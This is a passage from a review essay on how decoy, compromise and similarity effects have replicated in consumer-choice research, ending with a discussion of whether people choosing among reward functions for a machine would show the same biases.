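Frederick and colleagues also tried to repeat some published results. The best known is about magazine subscriptions, a version of which Dan Ariely's book *Predictably Irrational* made famous. A magazine offers a web subscription and a more expensive subscription to both print and web. The decoy is a print-only subscription at the same price as the combined one. In an MBA class, 43% of one group of about 30 students chose the combined subscription without the decoy, and 72% of another group chose it with the decoy. Among 256 picnickers, 26% chose the combined subscription without the decoy and 23% with it. Among 2,003 web users, the figures were 25% and 21%, but 18% of those who saw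 the print-only offer chose it, so many of them can't have been reading carefully.

One old result, for frozen orange juice, did replicate. The juices cost $2.00, $1.20 and $1.10 a can and had quality ratings of 70, 50 and 30. Adding the cheapest juice raised the share choosing the $1.20 juice from 26% to 56%. When a verbal description accompanied each rating, the share rose from 14% to 26%. With the description alone, it fell from 26% to 22%. Even where the share rose, the compromise effect may have caused part of the increase, because adding the cheapest juice also made the $1.20 juice the middle option.

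In the companion paper, *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, Yang and Lynn (2014) reached a similar conclusion with more attempts. They made 91 attempts across 23 kinds of product and obtained 11 reliable effects, significantly fewer than expected given how likely their studies were to detect a real effect. In one scenario, people chose between Coca-Cola and Sprite, with drinks called "Cola" and "Refreshe" as the decoys. Pictures and meaningful verbal descriptions substantially reduced the effect.

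Huber, Payne and Puto, who had published the first experiments in 1982, replied that the effect needs certain conditions and that many of the failed studies lacked them. People must not already have a strong preference between the target and the competitor. In their example of two restaurants, the chooser should be unsure whether ten more points in a rating are worth another $10. People must also notice that the decoy is inferior, and the decoy must be neither too unattractive nor too attractive. Simonson, in *Vices and virtues of misguided replications* (2014), argued that other considerations usually matter more than a decoy, so it is no surprise when they outweigh it. He said that properly designed studies often find the effect, particularly when price is one of the attributes. He also complained that Frederick and colleagues had not copied the earlier experiments accurately enough, and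 that most of the studies by Yang and Lynn had not really tested the effect.

These objections are persuasive for Kool-Aid and Coca-Cola, since most people know whether they prefer grape to cherry. They are less persuasive for the gambles, where both groups saw the same options and the same obviously inferior decoy, yet the effect still depended on whether probabilities were shown as numbers or as wheels. And if the objections are right, the effect requires a person who is undecided and spots the right comparison, which makes it narrower than the general feature of human choice that some researchers had announced. Crosetto and Gaudeul (2016) call it a clear limitation that this research has only studied people who are close to indifferent between the options.

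### Films, bottles and scarves

In 2021, Trendl, Stewart and Mullett published a study of film choices designed to address the objections. They arranged the choices so that people had no clear preference between the target and the competitor and could tell that the decoy was inferior, but they still found no decoy effect. Strong prior preferences therefore can't account for all the failures. Films are an unusual case, though, because they don't come with a list of attributes. Hasan and colleagues point out that people choosing among such options may have to come up with the attributes themselves.

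Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2023), in *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*, proposed a different distinction, between quantitative and qualitative attributes. Size, length and brightness are quantities even in a picture, so people can see that one bottle holds twice as much as another. Colour and shape are qualities, and people can't see that one scarf is twice as green as another is red. Brendl and colleagues expected decoys to work with quantities and to have a weaker or reversed effect with qualities.

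In their main test, the researchers asked nearly 1,500 people in Britain to imagine buying olive oil. Participants saw a photograph of a big bottle and a small bottle, both full, and read that bigger bottles cost more. The decoy was a third bottle, the same size as one of the others but with less oil. A big decoy raised the share of people choosing the big full bottle from 42.5% to 69.9%, and a small decoy raised the share choosing the small full bottle from 57.5% to 80.1%. Both changes correspond to a δ of about 1.1, as large as anything in the early experiments with beer and cars. The effect remained when the researchers added price tags, moved the decoy to the end of the row, or put the competitor between the decoy and its target.

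They found smaller effects with other quantities: the distance from a theatre seat to two speakers, the size and sharpness of photographic prints, and the areas of pool tables that stood for gambles. *The Attraction Effect in Information Visualization* (2016) reported good evidence for the effect in two experiments that showed the options as points on a scatterplot, and an inconclusive result in a third.

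When the options differed in qualities, the decoy lowered its target's share. In one experiment, people chose a logo for an imaginary business. The target and the competitor were in different typefaces, and the decoy was in the target's typeface with badly spaced letters. Adding the decoy lowered the target's share from 55% to 46%. In another experiment, adding a sign with a distorted arrow lowered the share of the well-drawn sign in similar colours from 40.3% to 31.5%. Only 1.5% of those who could choose the bad logo did so, and only two people chose the bad sign, so people choosing the decoys can't explain these drops. A third experiment, with scarves, gave a similar result but is harder to interpret, because the researchers first had to exclude the 577 participants, out of about 1,500, who preferred the supposed decoy to the target. In all three, δ is close to −0.4. Brendl and colleagues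 speculate that people treat the two similar options as members of one category, so the flaws of one make the other seem worse.

Their distinction accounts for the Kool-Aid result, since flavour is a quality, but not for the probability wheels, because the shaded part of a wheel is a quantity. The pool tables also showed probabilities as areas, yet they produced an effect, with a δ of about 0.24 for each decoy. The wheel and pool-table findings may be less contradictory than they look. A δ of 0.24 would have moved the share of the $33 gamble from 34% to about 40%. With roughly 200 people in each group, the wheel study had a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, so it could easily have missed a change of 6. Its results show that the effect was much weaker with wheels than with numbers, but they don't rule out a small effect.

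### A large test of how the menu looks

By this point, published studies disagreed about almost every detail of presentation, including whether to use numbers or pictures, whether to use rows or columns, and which options to place next to each other. Hasan and colleagues varied all of these in one experiment. Their study was a registered report, meaning the journal reviewed and accepted the plan before the researchers collected any data. That makes it harder to leave a disappointing result unpublished or to choose a favorable analysis afterwards.

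They recruited 2,293 people online, of whom 1,996 saw menus of three options and the rest saw menus of two. The products were highlighters, paper towels, walking shoes, apartments, laptops and cars, each with two attributes. Each person answered twelve questions, six with the attributes in a table of numbers and the same six with bar charts. Between the two sets, they named state capitals so that the first set would be less fresh in their minds. On the three-option menus, the decoy was a worse version of one of the other two options, chosen at random. Any general preference for one option therefore cancels out, and a relative share of the target (RST) of 0.5 would mean no decoy effect.

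The experiment crossed two kinds of display, two layouts and six orders, giving 24 conditions. The RST was significantly above one half in 23 of them, even after correcting for 24 tests. In the remaining condition it was 0.544, still in the expected direction. Over the whole experiment the RST was about 0.60, so people chose the target about one and a half times as often as the competitor, a δ of 0.41 in log-odds.

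Order mattered more than layout or whether the options were shown as numbers or bar charts. Numbers produced a stronger decoy effect than bar charts, with an RST of 0.62 against 0.58. Overall, the two layouts gave almost the same RST (0.602 and 0.603), although Cataldo and Cohen had found the effect in 2019 only in a layout that made it easy to compare options attribute by attribute.

| Order on the page | RST | δ |
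|---|---|---|
| Decoy, target, competitor | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Competitor, target, decoy | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Target, decoy, competitor | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Competitor, decoy, target | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Decoy, competitor, target | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Target, competitor, decoy | 0.56 | 0.25 |

In the two weakest orders, the competitor stands between the target and the decoy. This would be expected if the effect comes from comparing the target with the decoy, because adjacent options are easier to compare. The olive oil experiments are a partial exception, since a clear effect remained with the competitor in between. Hasan and colleagues suggest that the strongest order works so well because people read the decoy first and compare the other options with it.

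The experiment also found weaker effects for products that had produced strong ones before. In 2014, Noguchi and Stewart obtained RSTs of 0.82 and 0.80 with the paper towels and highlighters. With the same attribute values, Hasan and colleagues obtained about 0.64 for the two products together. They had picked these products because the earlier effects were strong, and a result picked for being large is usually partly due to luck, which doesn't carry over to the next sample. For the apartments, laptops and cars, which had new attribute values, they obtained only about 0.58. Only 11 of the 24 conditions for these products were significant on their own, compared with 20 of 24 for the old products. These counts exaggerate the difference, because splitting the data left each test with only about 450 choices, too few to detect an RST of 0.58 reliably.

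The new products might also have shown a weaker effect because both of their attributes were on scales that ran up to 10, which makes them easy to add up. One apartment scored 7.4 for size and 5.7 for location, and the other scored 5.9 and 7.2, so each totals 13.1. A decoy with scores of 6.3 and 5.0 totals 11.3. Anyone who adds the scores sees that the decoy falls below both apartments by the same amount, which gives them no reason to favour either. With highlighters, there is no obvious way to add brightness to the length of line that the ink will draw. Hasan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hayes, Holmes and Trueblood, which found that comparisons between attributes weaken the decoy effect.

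This is strong evidence that the effect exists, but only for a particular kind of choice. Every option had two explicit attributes, and each product had a single pair of main options. Participants received 50 cents whatever they chose, and they answered only twelve questions, partly because researchers think that context effects fade when people make many similar choices in a row. Presenting attributes as numbers also doesn't guarantee a decoy effect. In 2023, Liu and Trueblood used similar numerical displays to ask people to choose between tasks that differed in length and difficulty, and found a weak repulsion effect.

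### Which comparisons are easy?

Rath and Marupudi (2025) argue in *Re-evaluating the Numerical-Perceptual Distinction in the Attraction Effect* that the division between numbers and pictures is superficial. They propose that a decoy works when people can easily see that the target beats it but have trouble seeing that the competitor does. Numbers often create this imbalance, but other displays can too.

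Rath and Marupudi first tested displays that showed size as a picture and price as a number. People saw three black discs, each with a price printed on it, and were asked to imagine them as pieces of alloy. They had to choose the disc with the lowest price per unit of area, judging the area by eye. The target and the competitor were equally good value, but one was twice as large and cost twice as much. The decoy was worse value than both and close to the target in size and price. Among the 30 people who passed the attention checks, the average RST was 0.591, almost the same as in the much larger registered report.

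This task has a correct answer, unlike a choice between beers. Neither disc was better, so a preference for the target is an error of judgement rather than a matter of taste. The decoy pushed the error in one direction.

In their second experiment, fifty-five people judged sets of three fractions, and the researchers varied how hard it was to compare the competitor with the decoy. Comparing 4/7 with 3/7 is easy, for instance, but comparing 5/9 with 3/7 takes some arithmetic. They kept the target easy to compare with the decoy throughout, and controlled how hard it was to compare the target with the competitor. The decoy effect appeared when the competitor was hard to compare with the decoy and vanished when it was easy. Both conditions used only numbers, so the use of numbers can't explain the difference.

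The samples are small, but the result fits the decoy effect found with star-like shapes, where the target also beat the decoy more clearly than the competitor did. With rectangles, Trueblood and colleagues reported a small decoy effect in 2013, but Frederick and colleagues could not reproduce it. The ease-of-comparison account also fits the results with apartments, where adding up the scores makes the competitor as easy to compare with the decoy as the target is. It doesn't explain why a badly spaced logo would harm the good logo that resembles it. On its own, the account predicts that the effect will disappear in some settings, but in the experiments with qualities the effect reversed.

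### Decoys in real purchases

Unlike all these menus, a supermarket shelf has many options, nobody has arranged them to contain exactly one decoy, and the customers spend their own money. Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, looked for the effect in 3.6 million wine purchases that 755,158 customers of a British grocery chain made between August and October 2019. They chose wine because it comes in a standard bottle, most customers buy one at a time, and better wines tend to cost more. They measured quality by the average star rating on Vivino, a website where drinkers rate wines.

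The sales records listed what each customer bought but not what else was on the shelf, so Devine and colleagues had to reconstruct the menus. They assumed that every wine bought in a shop on a given day was available to everyone who bought wine there that day. They kept only wines with at least 1,000 purchases and menus of 5 to 20 wines, which left 24,803 menus. They picked 20 pairs of popular wines in which one was cheaper and the other had a better rating, and in which neither made up more than about three quarters of the choices.

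Each pair of wines appeared with up to 18 others, so there was no single decoy. The researchers averaged the prices and ratings of the other wines and checked whether either wine in the pair dominated that average. Dominating it raised the log-odds of choosing the cheaper wine by 0.08 and the better-rated wine by 0.04. Starting from an even split, these shifts give shares of 52% and 51%. Both are statistically significant because the data set is so large, but they are only about a fifth and a tenth of the 0.41 in the registered report.

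The average of the other wines is a crude stand-in for a decoy, because a wine can dominate the average without dominating any of the wines in it. Suppose the pair consists of a £6 wine rated 3.6 and a £9 wine rated 3.8, and the shelf also has a £4 wine rated 3.2 and a £10 wine rated 3.9. The two extra wines average £7 and 3.55, so the £6 wine dominates the average, but it dominates neither wine, since one is cheaper and the other is rated higher. A second analysis avoids this problem by measuring the proportion of the other wines that each member of the pair dominated. Customers favoured a wine more when it dominated a larger proportion of the others. Going from none of them to all of them corresponds to a δ of about 0.11 for the cheaper wine in a pair and 0.03 for the better-rated one.

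The effect was marked among people who seldom bought wine and almost absent among frequent buyers. Devine and colleagues think that regular buyers may rely on habit or on what they remember of the taste, and so compare the bottles less closely. The 1982 experimenters' reply would predict this difference, because people who already know which wine they like are hard to sway. Alternatively, as the researchers acknowledge, Vivino ratings may be a poorer guide to what experienced buyers consider good, in which case the analysis would misjudge which wines those buyers saw as decoys.

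The method probably underestimates the effect. The reconstructed menu omits any wine so bad that nobody bought it that day, although such a wine would have been the purest decoy. Shoppers also may not have noticed which wines were worse, especially as quality isn't printed on the label. But the menus weren't assigned at random. Shops with many overpriced wines may attract different customers from shops with few, which could create a difference unrelated to decoys. The analysis adjusted for the number of wines, the best and average prices and ratings, and the day of the week, but not for who shopped where.

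People in the wine study spent real money, but the study also differed from the laboratory experiments in the number of options, the visibility of the attributes and the absence of a designed menu, so we can't tell from this comparison whether spending real money stops people from falling for decoys.

Randomised experiments in real markets would provide stronger evidence, and one is especially relevant to Alice's plane tickets. In 2022, Rafai, Babutsidze and colleagues reported a large field experiment on an online flight aggregator, a site that collects fares from many sellers. They found no evidence of a decoy effect among the flights the site recommended. A lack of numerical attributes probably doesn't explain this result, since a flight's price and departure time are both numbers. But travellers often have firm views about when they want to leave, and that alone could have weakened the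 effect.

### Effect sizes on one scale

The table below gives these results as values of δ. When an experiment gives an RST and has balanced its decoys,

δ = ln[RST / (1 − RST)]

For comparisons between people who saw the decoy and people who didn't, δ is the difference in log-odds between the two groups, as in the beer example.

| Setting | Source | Result | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper towels, numbers, 2014 | Noguchi and Stewart | RST 0.82 | 1.5 |
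| Olive oil bottles in photographs | Brendl and colleagues | 42.5% to 69.9%; 57.5% to 80.1% | 1.1 |
| Gambles, probability as a number | Frederick and colleagues | 21% to 37% | 0.8 |
| Six products, numbers | Hasan and colleagues | RST 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Six products, all displays | Hasan and colleagues | RST 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Discs with printed prices | Rath and Marupudi | RST 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Six products, bar charts | Hasan and colleagues | RST 0.58 | 0.33 |
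| Three new products, all displays | Hasan and colleagues | RST 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Wine purchases | Devine and colleagues | 50% to 51% or 52% | 0.04 to 0.08 |
| Gambles, probability as a wheel | Frederick and colleagues | 34% to 35% | 0.04 |
| Magazine subscriptions, two replications | Frederick and colleagues | 26% to 23%; 25% to 21% | −0.07 and 0.04 |
| Scarves, logos and signs | Brendl and colleagues | Falls of 9 to 10 points | −0.4 |

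A δ of 0.3 to 0.5 is a reasonable expectation when someone chooses once between unfamiliar options with clear numerical attributes. The registered report deserves the most weight because it is large and its analysis was fixed in advance. The values above 1 come from products that researchers had selected for their strong effects, or from displays that made it very obvious that the decoy was inferior.

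These figures describe groups, and the shift in one person's choices can be larger. Suppose Alice favours one of two options by log-odds of 1.5, and so chooses it 82% of the time, and that every decoy shifts her by 0.5 towards its target. A decoy for her favourite raises its share from 82% to 88%, and a decoy for the other option raises its share from 18% to 27%. The target's average share across the two cases is 57.5%, which converts to a δ of only 0.30. Pooling people with different preferences understates the shift in the same way. Group shares also don't show whether everybody shifts moderately or a few people shift a lot, and the contrast between occasional and regular wine buyers suggests that people differ.

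## How well have the compromise and similarity effects replicated?

Most studies that looked for the compromise effect found it, including experiments in which people paid for what they chose. The similarity effect is less reliable. It is small on average, and in at least one experiment it reversed when the researchers changed the page layout. Researchers have studied both effects less closely than the decoy effect, and neither seems to have a registered report like the one on decoys.

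### How often the middle option gains

Neumann, Sinha and Böckenholt (2011), in *The Impact of Research Design on the Compromise Effect*, combined 83 comparisons from 13 studies. For each comparison, they calculated how much the log odds of choosing an option changed when it became the middle one. On average, the middle option gained both relative to its original rival and as a share of all choices. Undergraduates behaved much like other people, and the distance between the extremes made no clear difference. Small studies didn't report larger effects than big ones, which is mildly reassuring because they would have if journals had published them only when the results were striking.

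*A meta-analysis of extremeness aversion* (2016), by the same researchers, extended the work to 142 observations of people's tendency to avoid extreme options. It again found that people choose middle options significantly more often than others, but the strength of the effect depended heavily on how the experimenters set up the choice. The effect was weaker when people traded price against quality and when the products were nondurable. It was stronger when the options had more attributes, when the products were practical, and when the added option was of high rather than low quality. The last result would mean that, for Alice, adding a $10 flight at 10 a.m. helps the $8 flight more than adding a $4 flight at 1 a.m. helps the $6 one.

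Presenting attributes without numbers also strengthened the compromise effect, whereas decoys tend to work best with numbers. This may be because people can see which of three options is in the middle without calculating anything.

### One pattern of choices, several answers

Researchers measure the compromise effect in different ways, which can give different results for the same choices. Suppose a group splits evenly between the $6 flight at 4 a.m. and the $8 flight at 7 a.m. Suppose being in the middle multiplies a flight's odds against the other by 1.5, a context shift (δ) of about 0.41, and any added flight takes 20% of choices.

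| Menu | $4 flight | $6 flight | $8 flight | $10 flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair | | 50% | 50% | |
| With the $10 flight | | 32% | 48% | 20% |
| With the $4 flight | 20% | 48% | 32% | |

Between the first two rows, the $8 flight's absolute share fell from 50% to 48%, which shows no compromise effect, but its share of the choices going to either original flight rose to 60%, which shows a clear one. Comparing the last two rows makes the effect look larger still, with the $8 flight gaining 16 percentage points from being in the middle. A researcher might instead report only that 48% of people chose the middle flight, but as with Simonson's calculators, that figure alone doesn't prove a context effect.

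Adding a third flight to the original pair tends to lower the absolute shares of the first two, because the new flight takes its choices from them. When both menus have three flights, each has already lost choices to an added flight. The added flights also shift the log odds in opposite directions, so the two menus differ by 0.81, twice the shift on either one. For Simonson's batteries the difference was 1.07, which suggests that each extreme option shifted the log odds by a little over 0.5, if both had equal effects.

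Relative share is the measure that matters for a machine using the Boltzmann rule. Cai and Pleskac (2023), in *Where are the context effects?*, combined 29,538 observations from 23 papers and found that the decoy, compromise and similarity effects all reliably changed relative share, but that the decoy and compromise effects changed absolute share only weakly.

Relative share can also mislead if researchers add up choices across menus before calculating it. *A robust Bayesian test for identifying context effects in multiattribute decision-making* (Katsimpokis, Fontanesi and Rieskamp, 2022) gives an example with two cars. Someone picks car A 30 times and car B 20 times when A is in the middle of the menu, then A 15 times and B 10 times when B is in the middle. The odds are 3 to 2 in favour of A both times, so there is no context effect. But many researchers add up the choices from both menus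 first. The middle car then has 40 choices out of 75, or 53%, which looks like a small compromise effect. Averaging the middle car's shares on the two menus, 60% and 40%, gives the correct figure of 50%.

The error arises when the third option is chosen more often from one menu than from the other. This rarely happens with decoys, because hardly anyone picks them, but extreme options and near-duplicates can be popular. Katsimpokis and colleagues compared the two methods on five studies, with 738 participants in total, that had each tested all three effects. The methods led to different conclusions in four of the fifteen cases, all involving the compromise or similarity effect.

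### Five studies that tested all three effects

Berkowitsch, Scheibehenne and Rieskamp (2014) ran the first of the five studies, in which 48 people chose among products such as notebook computers. Liew, Howe and Little (2016) repeated it with 134 people. Trueblood and colleagues ran two of the others. In one, people picked the likely murderer from three suspects, and in the other they picked the largest of three rectangles. In the fifth, *The comparison process as an account of variation* (2018), Cataldo and Cohen had people choose among apartments. Katsimpokis and colleagues reanalysed the data from only one of its two page layouts.

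For the compromise and similarity effects, the table gives the midpoint of each 95% interval for δ, then its ends, from their corrected analysis.

| Task | Decoy | Compromise | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products, 48 people | 0.53 | 0.34 (0.15 to 0.54) | 0.15 (−0.04 to 0.35) |
| Products again, 134 people | 0.46 | 0.16 (0.00 to 0.32) | 0.06 (−0.09 to 0.22) |
| Murder suspects | 0.31 | 0.18 (−0.01 to 0.38) | 0.07 (−0.10 to 0.25) |
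| Largest rectangle | 0.12 | 0.09 (−0.08 to 0.26) | 0.18 (0.03 to 0.33) |
| Apartments, one layout | 0.09 | 0.01 (−0.08 to 0.10) | −0.04 (−0.14 to 0.06) |

A simple average of each column gives about 0.30 for decoys, 0.16 for compromise and 0.09 for similarity. A δ of 0.16 would raise an option's share from 50% to 54%, and a δ of 0.09 would raise it to 52%. These averages are only a rough guide because the tasks are so different.

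The studies in the first two rows come closest to a direct replication. The larger study found nearly the same decoy effect as the smaller one, but its compromise effect was only about half as large and its similarity effect less than half as large.

Katsimpokis and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. Only the first product study supported a compromise effect. None of the five supported a similarity effect, and four gave evidence against one. The calculation treats very large effects as quite plausible from the outset, so it can count a small but real effect as evidence for no effect. These results are therefore stronger evidence against a large similarity effect than against one of 0.05 or 0.1.

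That may partly explain why Cai and Pleskac reached a more favourable verdict on the similarity effect, since a large collection of data can reveal a small shift. Some of the original studies may also have found similarity effects because they added up the menus. Cai and Pleskac warn that nearly all the studies arranged the attributes in much the same way, and that two leading models make different predictions for other arrangements. That leaves little basis for predicting the size of the effect on an unfamiliar kind of menu.

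### When people have to pay

In most experiments on the compromise effect, people only say what they would buy. Müller, Kroll and Vogt (2009), in *Fact or Artifact*, made the choices binding. They paid 233 female students in Germany €8 each and waited two weeks, so that the money would feel like the students' own. Each student then saw familiar brands of toothpaste and shampoo at seven sets of prices, and could refuse to buy. Afterwards she drew one set of prices at random and had to carry out the decision she had made at those prices.

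Half the students saw a cheap brand and a medium-priced one, and the other half also saw a premium brand. Hardly any of them chose the premium brand, but its presence changed how they chose between the other two.

| Product | Cheap and medium brands, without premium | Cheap and medium brands, with premium | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toothpaste | 75.2% and 24.8% | 61.7% and 36.1% | 0.57 |
| Shampoo | 73.9% and 26.1% | 63.9% and 35.9% | 0.46 |

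The percentages leave out refusals. With refusals included, the medium-priced toothpaste went from about 19% to 29% of all decisions and the medium-priced shampoo from about 15% to 26%. Adding the premium brand therefore raised their absolute shares too, which violates regularity. The significance tests treated every purchase as independent, although each student made up to seven per product, so the reported p-values overstate how certain the results are.

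A preference for the middle option may not explain the whole shift. At one set of prices, the "medium-priced" toothpaste cost €0.99 and the "cheap" one €1.19, so the "medium-priced" brand was no longer in the middle on price. Adding the premium brand still raised the "medium-priced" brand's share by 17 percentage points. Müller and colleagues suggest that a very expensive brand makes the other price differences look small, so buyers pay more attention to quality. Under either explanation, a machine that assumed fixed odds between the two lower-priced brands would misread these buyers.

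*How durable are compromise effects?* (Lichters, Müller and colleagues, 2016) found that the compromise effect also held for durable goods when people could inspect real branded products, had to pay for any they chose, and could decline to buy. The effect seemed stronger for durable goods than for everyday items, which the researchers attribute to people thinking harder about durable goods. In a second experiment, they temporarily lowered participants' serotonin, which impairs thinking, and the effect shrank. If they are right, asking someone to choose carefully may strengthen the compromise effect.

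In *Context effects in consumer decision-making*, Lang (2026) reviewed 460 tests of 15 context effects from marketing journals and found that many still involved no real purchases. The decoy and compromise effects had the firmest support from realistic studies, but direct comparisons suggest that realism usually weakens the compromise effect. Lang lists two papers in which real payment reduced it and one in which payment made no clear difference. The effect was also weaker when people had the option to buy nothing or knew more about the product. The similarity effect isn't among the 15, and the evidence for it comes mainly from laboratory tasks with little at stake.

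Menus with more than three options need separate evidence. In nine studies with 9,671 participants, *Seemingly More Extreme* found that people chose objectively more extreme options from larger menus, both in hypothetical choices and in choices with real incentives. A larger menu often has several options near each end, so each of them seems less extreme. An estimate from menus of three could therefore be wrong for a menu of five candidate objectives, even about which options people will avoid.

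### Rows, columns and eye movements

Cataldo and Cohen had 436 students choose among apartments whose ratings for size and location appeared as horizontal bars. Every student used two layouts. In one, each column held a single attribute, which made it easy to compare all three apartments on size and then on location. In the other, each column held a single apartment, which made it easier to take in one apartment at a time.

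The researchers reported how much each apartment's share changed between menus. In log-odds, those changes are approximately as follows.

| Effect | Columns of attributes | Columns of apartments |
|---|---|---|
| Decoy | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| Compromise | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Similarity | −0.10 | 0.09 |

When the columns were attributes, the decoy and compromise effects appeared and the similarity effect reversed. When the columns were apartments, the similarity effect appeared, the compromise effect reversed slightly, and the decoy effect disappeared. Cataldo and Cohen also reanalysed eye movements that Noguchi and Stewart recorded in 2014. They report that the compromise effect was associated with more glances between options on the same attribute, and the similarity effect with more glances between attributes of the same option.

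There are two reasons for caution. When Katsimpokis and colleagues modelled each person's choices on each menu, they found no reliable compromise or similarity effect in the layout with columns of apartments. Hasan and colleagues, in a much larger registered report, found that layout made almost no difference to the decoy effect, so layout may also influence the other two effects less than it first appeared. The compromise result has some independent support, since Chang and Liu reported a similar pattern in 2008.

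Time pressure might also matter, because comparing options one attribute at a time seems to take longer. Students were slower with columns of attributes, and slowest of all on the menus designed to test the similarity effect. But Cataldo and Cohen set no deadlines, so we can't tell from response times alone how people would choose in a hurry.

### Why one correction won't suit everyone

Berkowitsch and colleagues found that people with a strong decoy effect also tended to have a strong compromise effect and a weak or reversed similarity effect. Trueblood and colleagues saw the same pattern with rectangles in 2015. In the reanalysis by Katsimpokis and colleagues, the decoy effect correlated positively with the compromise effect in all five studies (0.23 to 0.55) and negatively with the similarity effect in all five (−0.26 to −0.55). The compromise and similarity effects were also negatively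 correlated (−0.12 to −0.77), though two of the five intervals included zero. These correlations were mostly about the same however the researchers combined the menus, which makes them more secure than the average effects.

In each case, the added option has a close neighbour among the original two. The decoy and compromise effects are shifts towards that neighbour, and the similarity effect is a shift away from it. The pattern could therefore arise if people differ in how far an added option draws them towards its neighbour. Those it draws strongly would show the decoy and compromise effects and a reversed similarity effect, and those it pushes away would show the opposite. Cataldo and Cohen's students mostly showed the first combination when the columns held attributes.

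The average shift can therefore be near zero even when individual shifts are large. Suppose adding a similar option shifts one designer's log odds by 0.4 in the usual direction and another's by 0.2 in the opposite direction. A machine that subtracts the average shift, 0.1, from both will reduce its error for the first designer from 0.4 to 0.3 but increase its error for the second from 0.2 to 0.3.

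The machine could instead measure a designer's response to decoys and use it to predict the other effects, but only roughly. Even a correlation of −0.55 accounts for only about 30% of the variation between people in the similarity effect, and one of −0.26 accounts for about 7%.

The strength of the compromise effect also seems to depend on what a person cares about. Müller, in *TO BE OR NOT TO BE PRICE-CONSCIOUS*, found that the effect survived under market-like conditions, but Lang lists Müller's work among the evidence that it is weaker in buyers who focus on price than in those who focus on quality. This is a problem for a machine inferring how much Alice values sleep over money, because the size of the correction may depend on that same preference.

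A designer's own record of choices might be a better guide. UCLA Anderson Review describes research by Simonson, Sela and Sood suggesting that avoiding extremes is partly an ingrained habit. If so, a designer who favours the middle on one menu should tend to do so on others, and the machine could estimate that tendency from repeated choices. It would have to vary which candidate was in the middle to distinguish the habit from a real preference for one candidate.

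## Would a designer choosing among reward functions show these effects?

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether designers show these effects when choosing among reward functions. The experiments on context effects used options such as beers, apartments and bottles of oil, and none asked a designer to choose among objectives for a machine. Mindermann and colleagues, who proposed the menus, simulated a designer who followed the Boltzmann rule exactly, and left user studies to future work. They acknowledged that their comparison of menu sizes unrealistically assumed that people answer large menus as well as small ones. For now, the best evidence comes from studies of people working with reward functions and from the kinds of menu a machine would show them.

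### People who write, tune and pick reward functions

The closest experiment is by Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*. They recruited 11 people with experience of reinforcement learning (RL) and used Hungry-Thirsty, a small grid game in which an agent looks for food and water, can't eat while it is thirsty, and should spend as little time hungry as possible. The candidate reward functions were written by practitioners in a 2023 study by Booth and colleagues, which found that practitioners struggle to write good rewards for this game. Participants saw two reward functions at a time and picked the one that better matched an expert's ranking of 12 video clips.

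When participants saw only the reward functions, they picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time, and about half of them did no better than chance. One complained that it was "very hard to just look at the reward function" and guess the result. The success rate rose to 93% when the screen also showed a score for how closely each function's ranking of the clips matched the expert's, and to 95% when it showed a chart as well.

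These figures come from menus of two, so they can't show the effect of a third option, but they suggest how much a context shift (δ) could matter. A success rate of 65% corresponds to log odds of 0.62. The large registered report on decoys found an average δ of 0.41, and a shift of that size would move 65% down to 55% or up to 74%. Starting from 93%, it would give 90% or 95%. The same δ therefore sways a designer much more when they can barely tell which candidate is better.

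In most other studies, people wrote or adjusted rewards instead of picking them. Ratner and colleagues had participants set weights with sliders. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), 14 robotics experts designed rewards for a simplified driving task over four rounds. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), 11 people tuned the weights for landing a simulated spacecraft and ended up with very different values, especially for distance, tilt, crashes and safe landings. The differences might mean that people have no definite weights in mind, but they might also mean very little, since many sets of weights produce the same behaviour.

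Some newer systems do offer people a menu. In *ICPL*, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2024) had a language model write six reward functions, trained an agent on each, and showed a person the six resulting videos. The person picked the best and the worst, the language model used those picks to write six more functions, and the process ran for five rounds. To measure human effort, Yu and colleagues counted each pick of the best video as five pairwise comparisons. That is fair for this purpose, but it doesn't show that a person would make the same choices if shown the videos two at a time.

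*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* lists REvolve, another system that selects rewards using human preferences. None of these studies seems to have shown people the same two candidates both with and without a third, which a test of context effects requires. Running this test would take little extra work, because systems like ICPL already produce the videos.

### How the task differs from shopping

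The consumer experiments suggest whether several features of a designer's task should strengthen or weaken these effects. This is an inference, because nobody has varied these features in experiments with designers.

These effects probably depend most on how the machine displays the candidates. If it shows only the weights, decoys should have little effect, even though they usually work best with numbers. A quality rating of 70 is better than 50 for everyone, but whether a penalty of 3 for flying overnight is better than a penalty of 1 depends on the person. Alice would have to work out which flight each candidate books before she could see that one was inferior. But she can see at a glance which penalty is in the middle, so showing the weights should encourage the compromise effect.

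The variant in which the designer sets one weight at a time looks especially vulnerable to a bias towards middle options. Mindermann and colleagues let weights run from −9 to 9, so the middle of the scale is zero. A designer who chose a weight too close to the middle would lead the machine to conclude that the feature matters less than it does.

Videos should have a different effect. If Brendl and colleagues' distinction between quantities and qualities carries over, a slower copy of a good behaviour should make the original more popular, and a clumsy-looking copy should make it less popular. But a candidate won't work as a decoy on Alice if she can't see what is wrong with it. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers watched videos of robots and rated whether they had done the task. Their ratings correlated with the benchmark's scores at 0.78 for simple manipulation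 tasks but only 0.36 for tasks that involved helping a patient, where success depends on things like contact force. One robot that scored well at scratching an itch had at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

Expertise should weaken the effects, as it seemed to among regular wine buyers, but only if it gives the designer firm views about the candidates. Muslimani's participants knew a lot about RL and still found it hard to choose between two rewards. Higher stakes could weaken or strengthen the effects. Real payment usually weakens the compromise effect, but Simonson's students showed a stronger decoy effect when they expected to justify their choices, as designers on a team often must.

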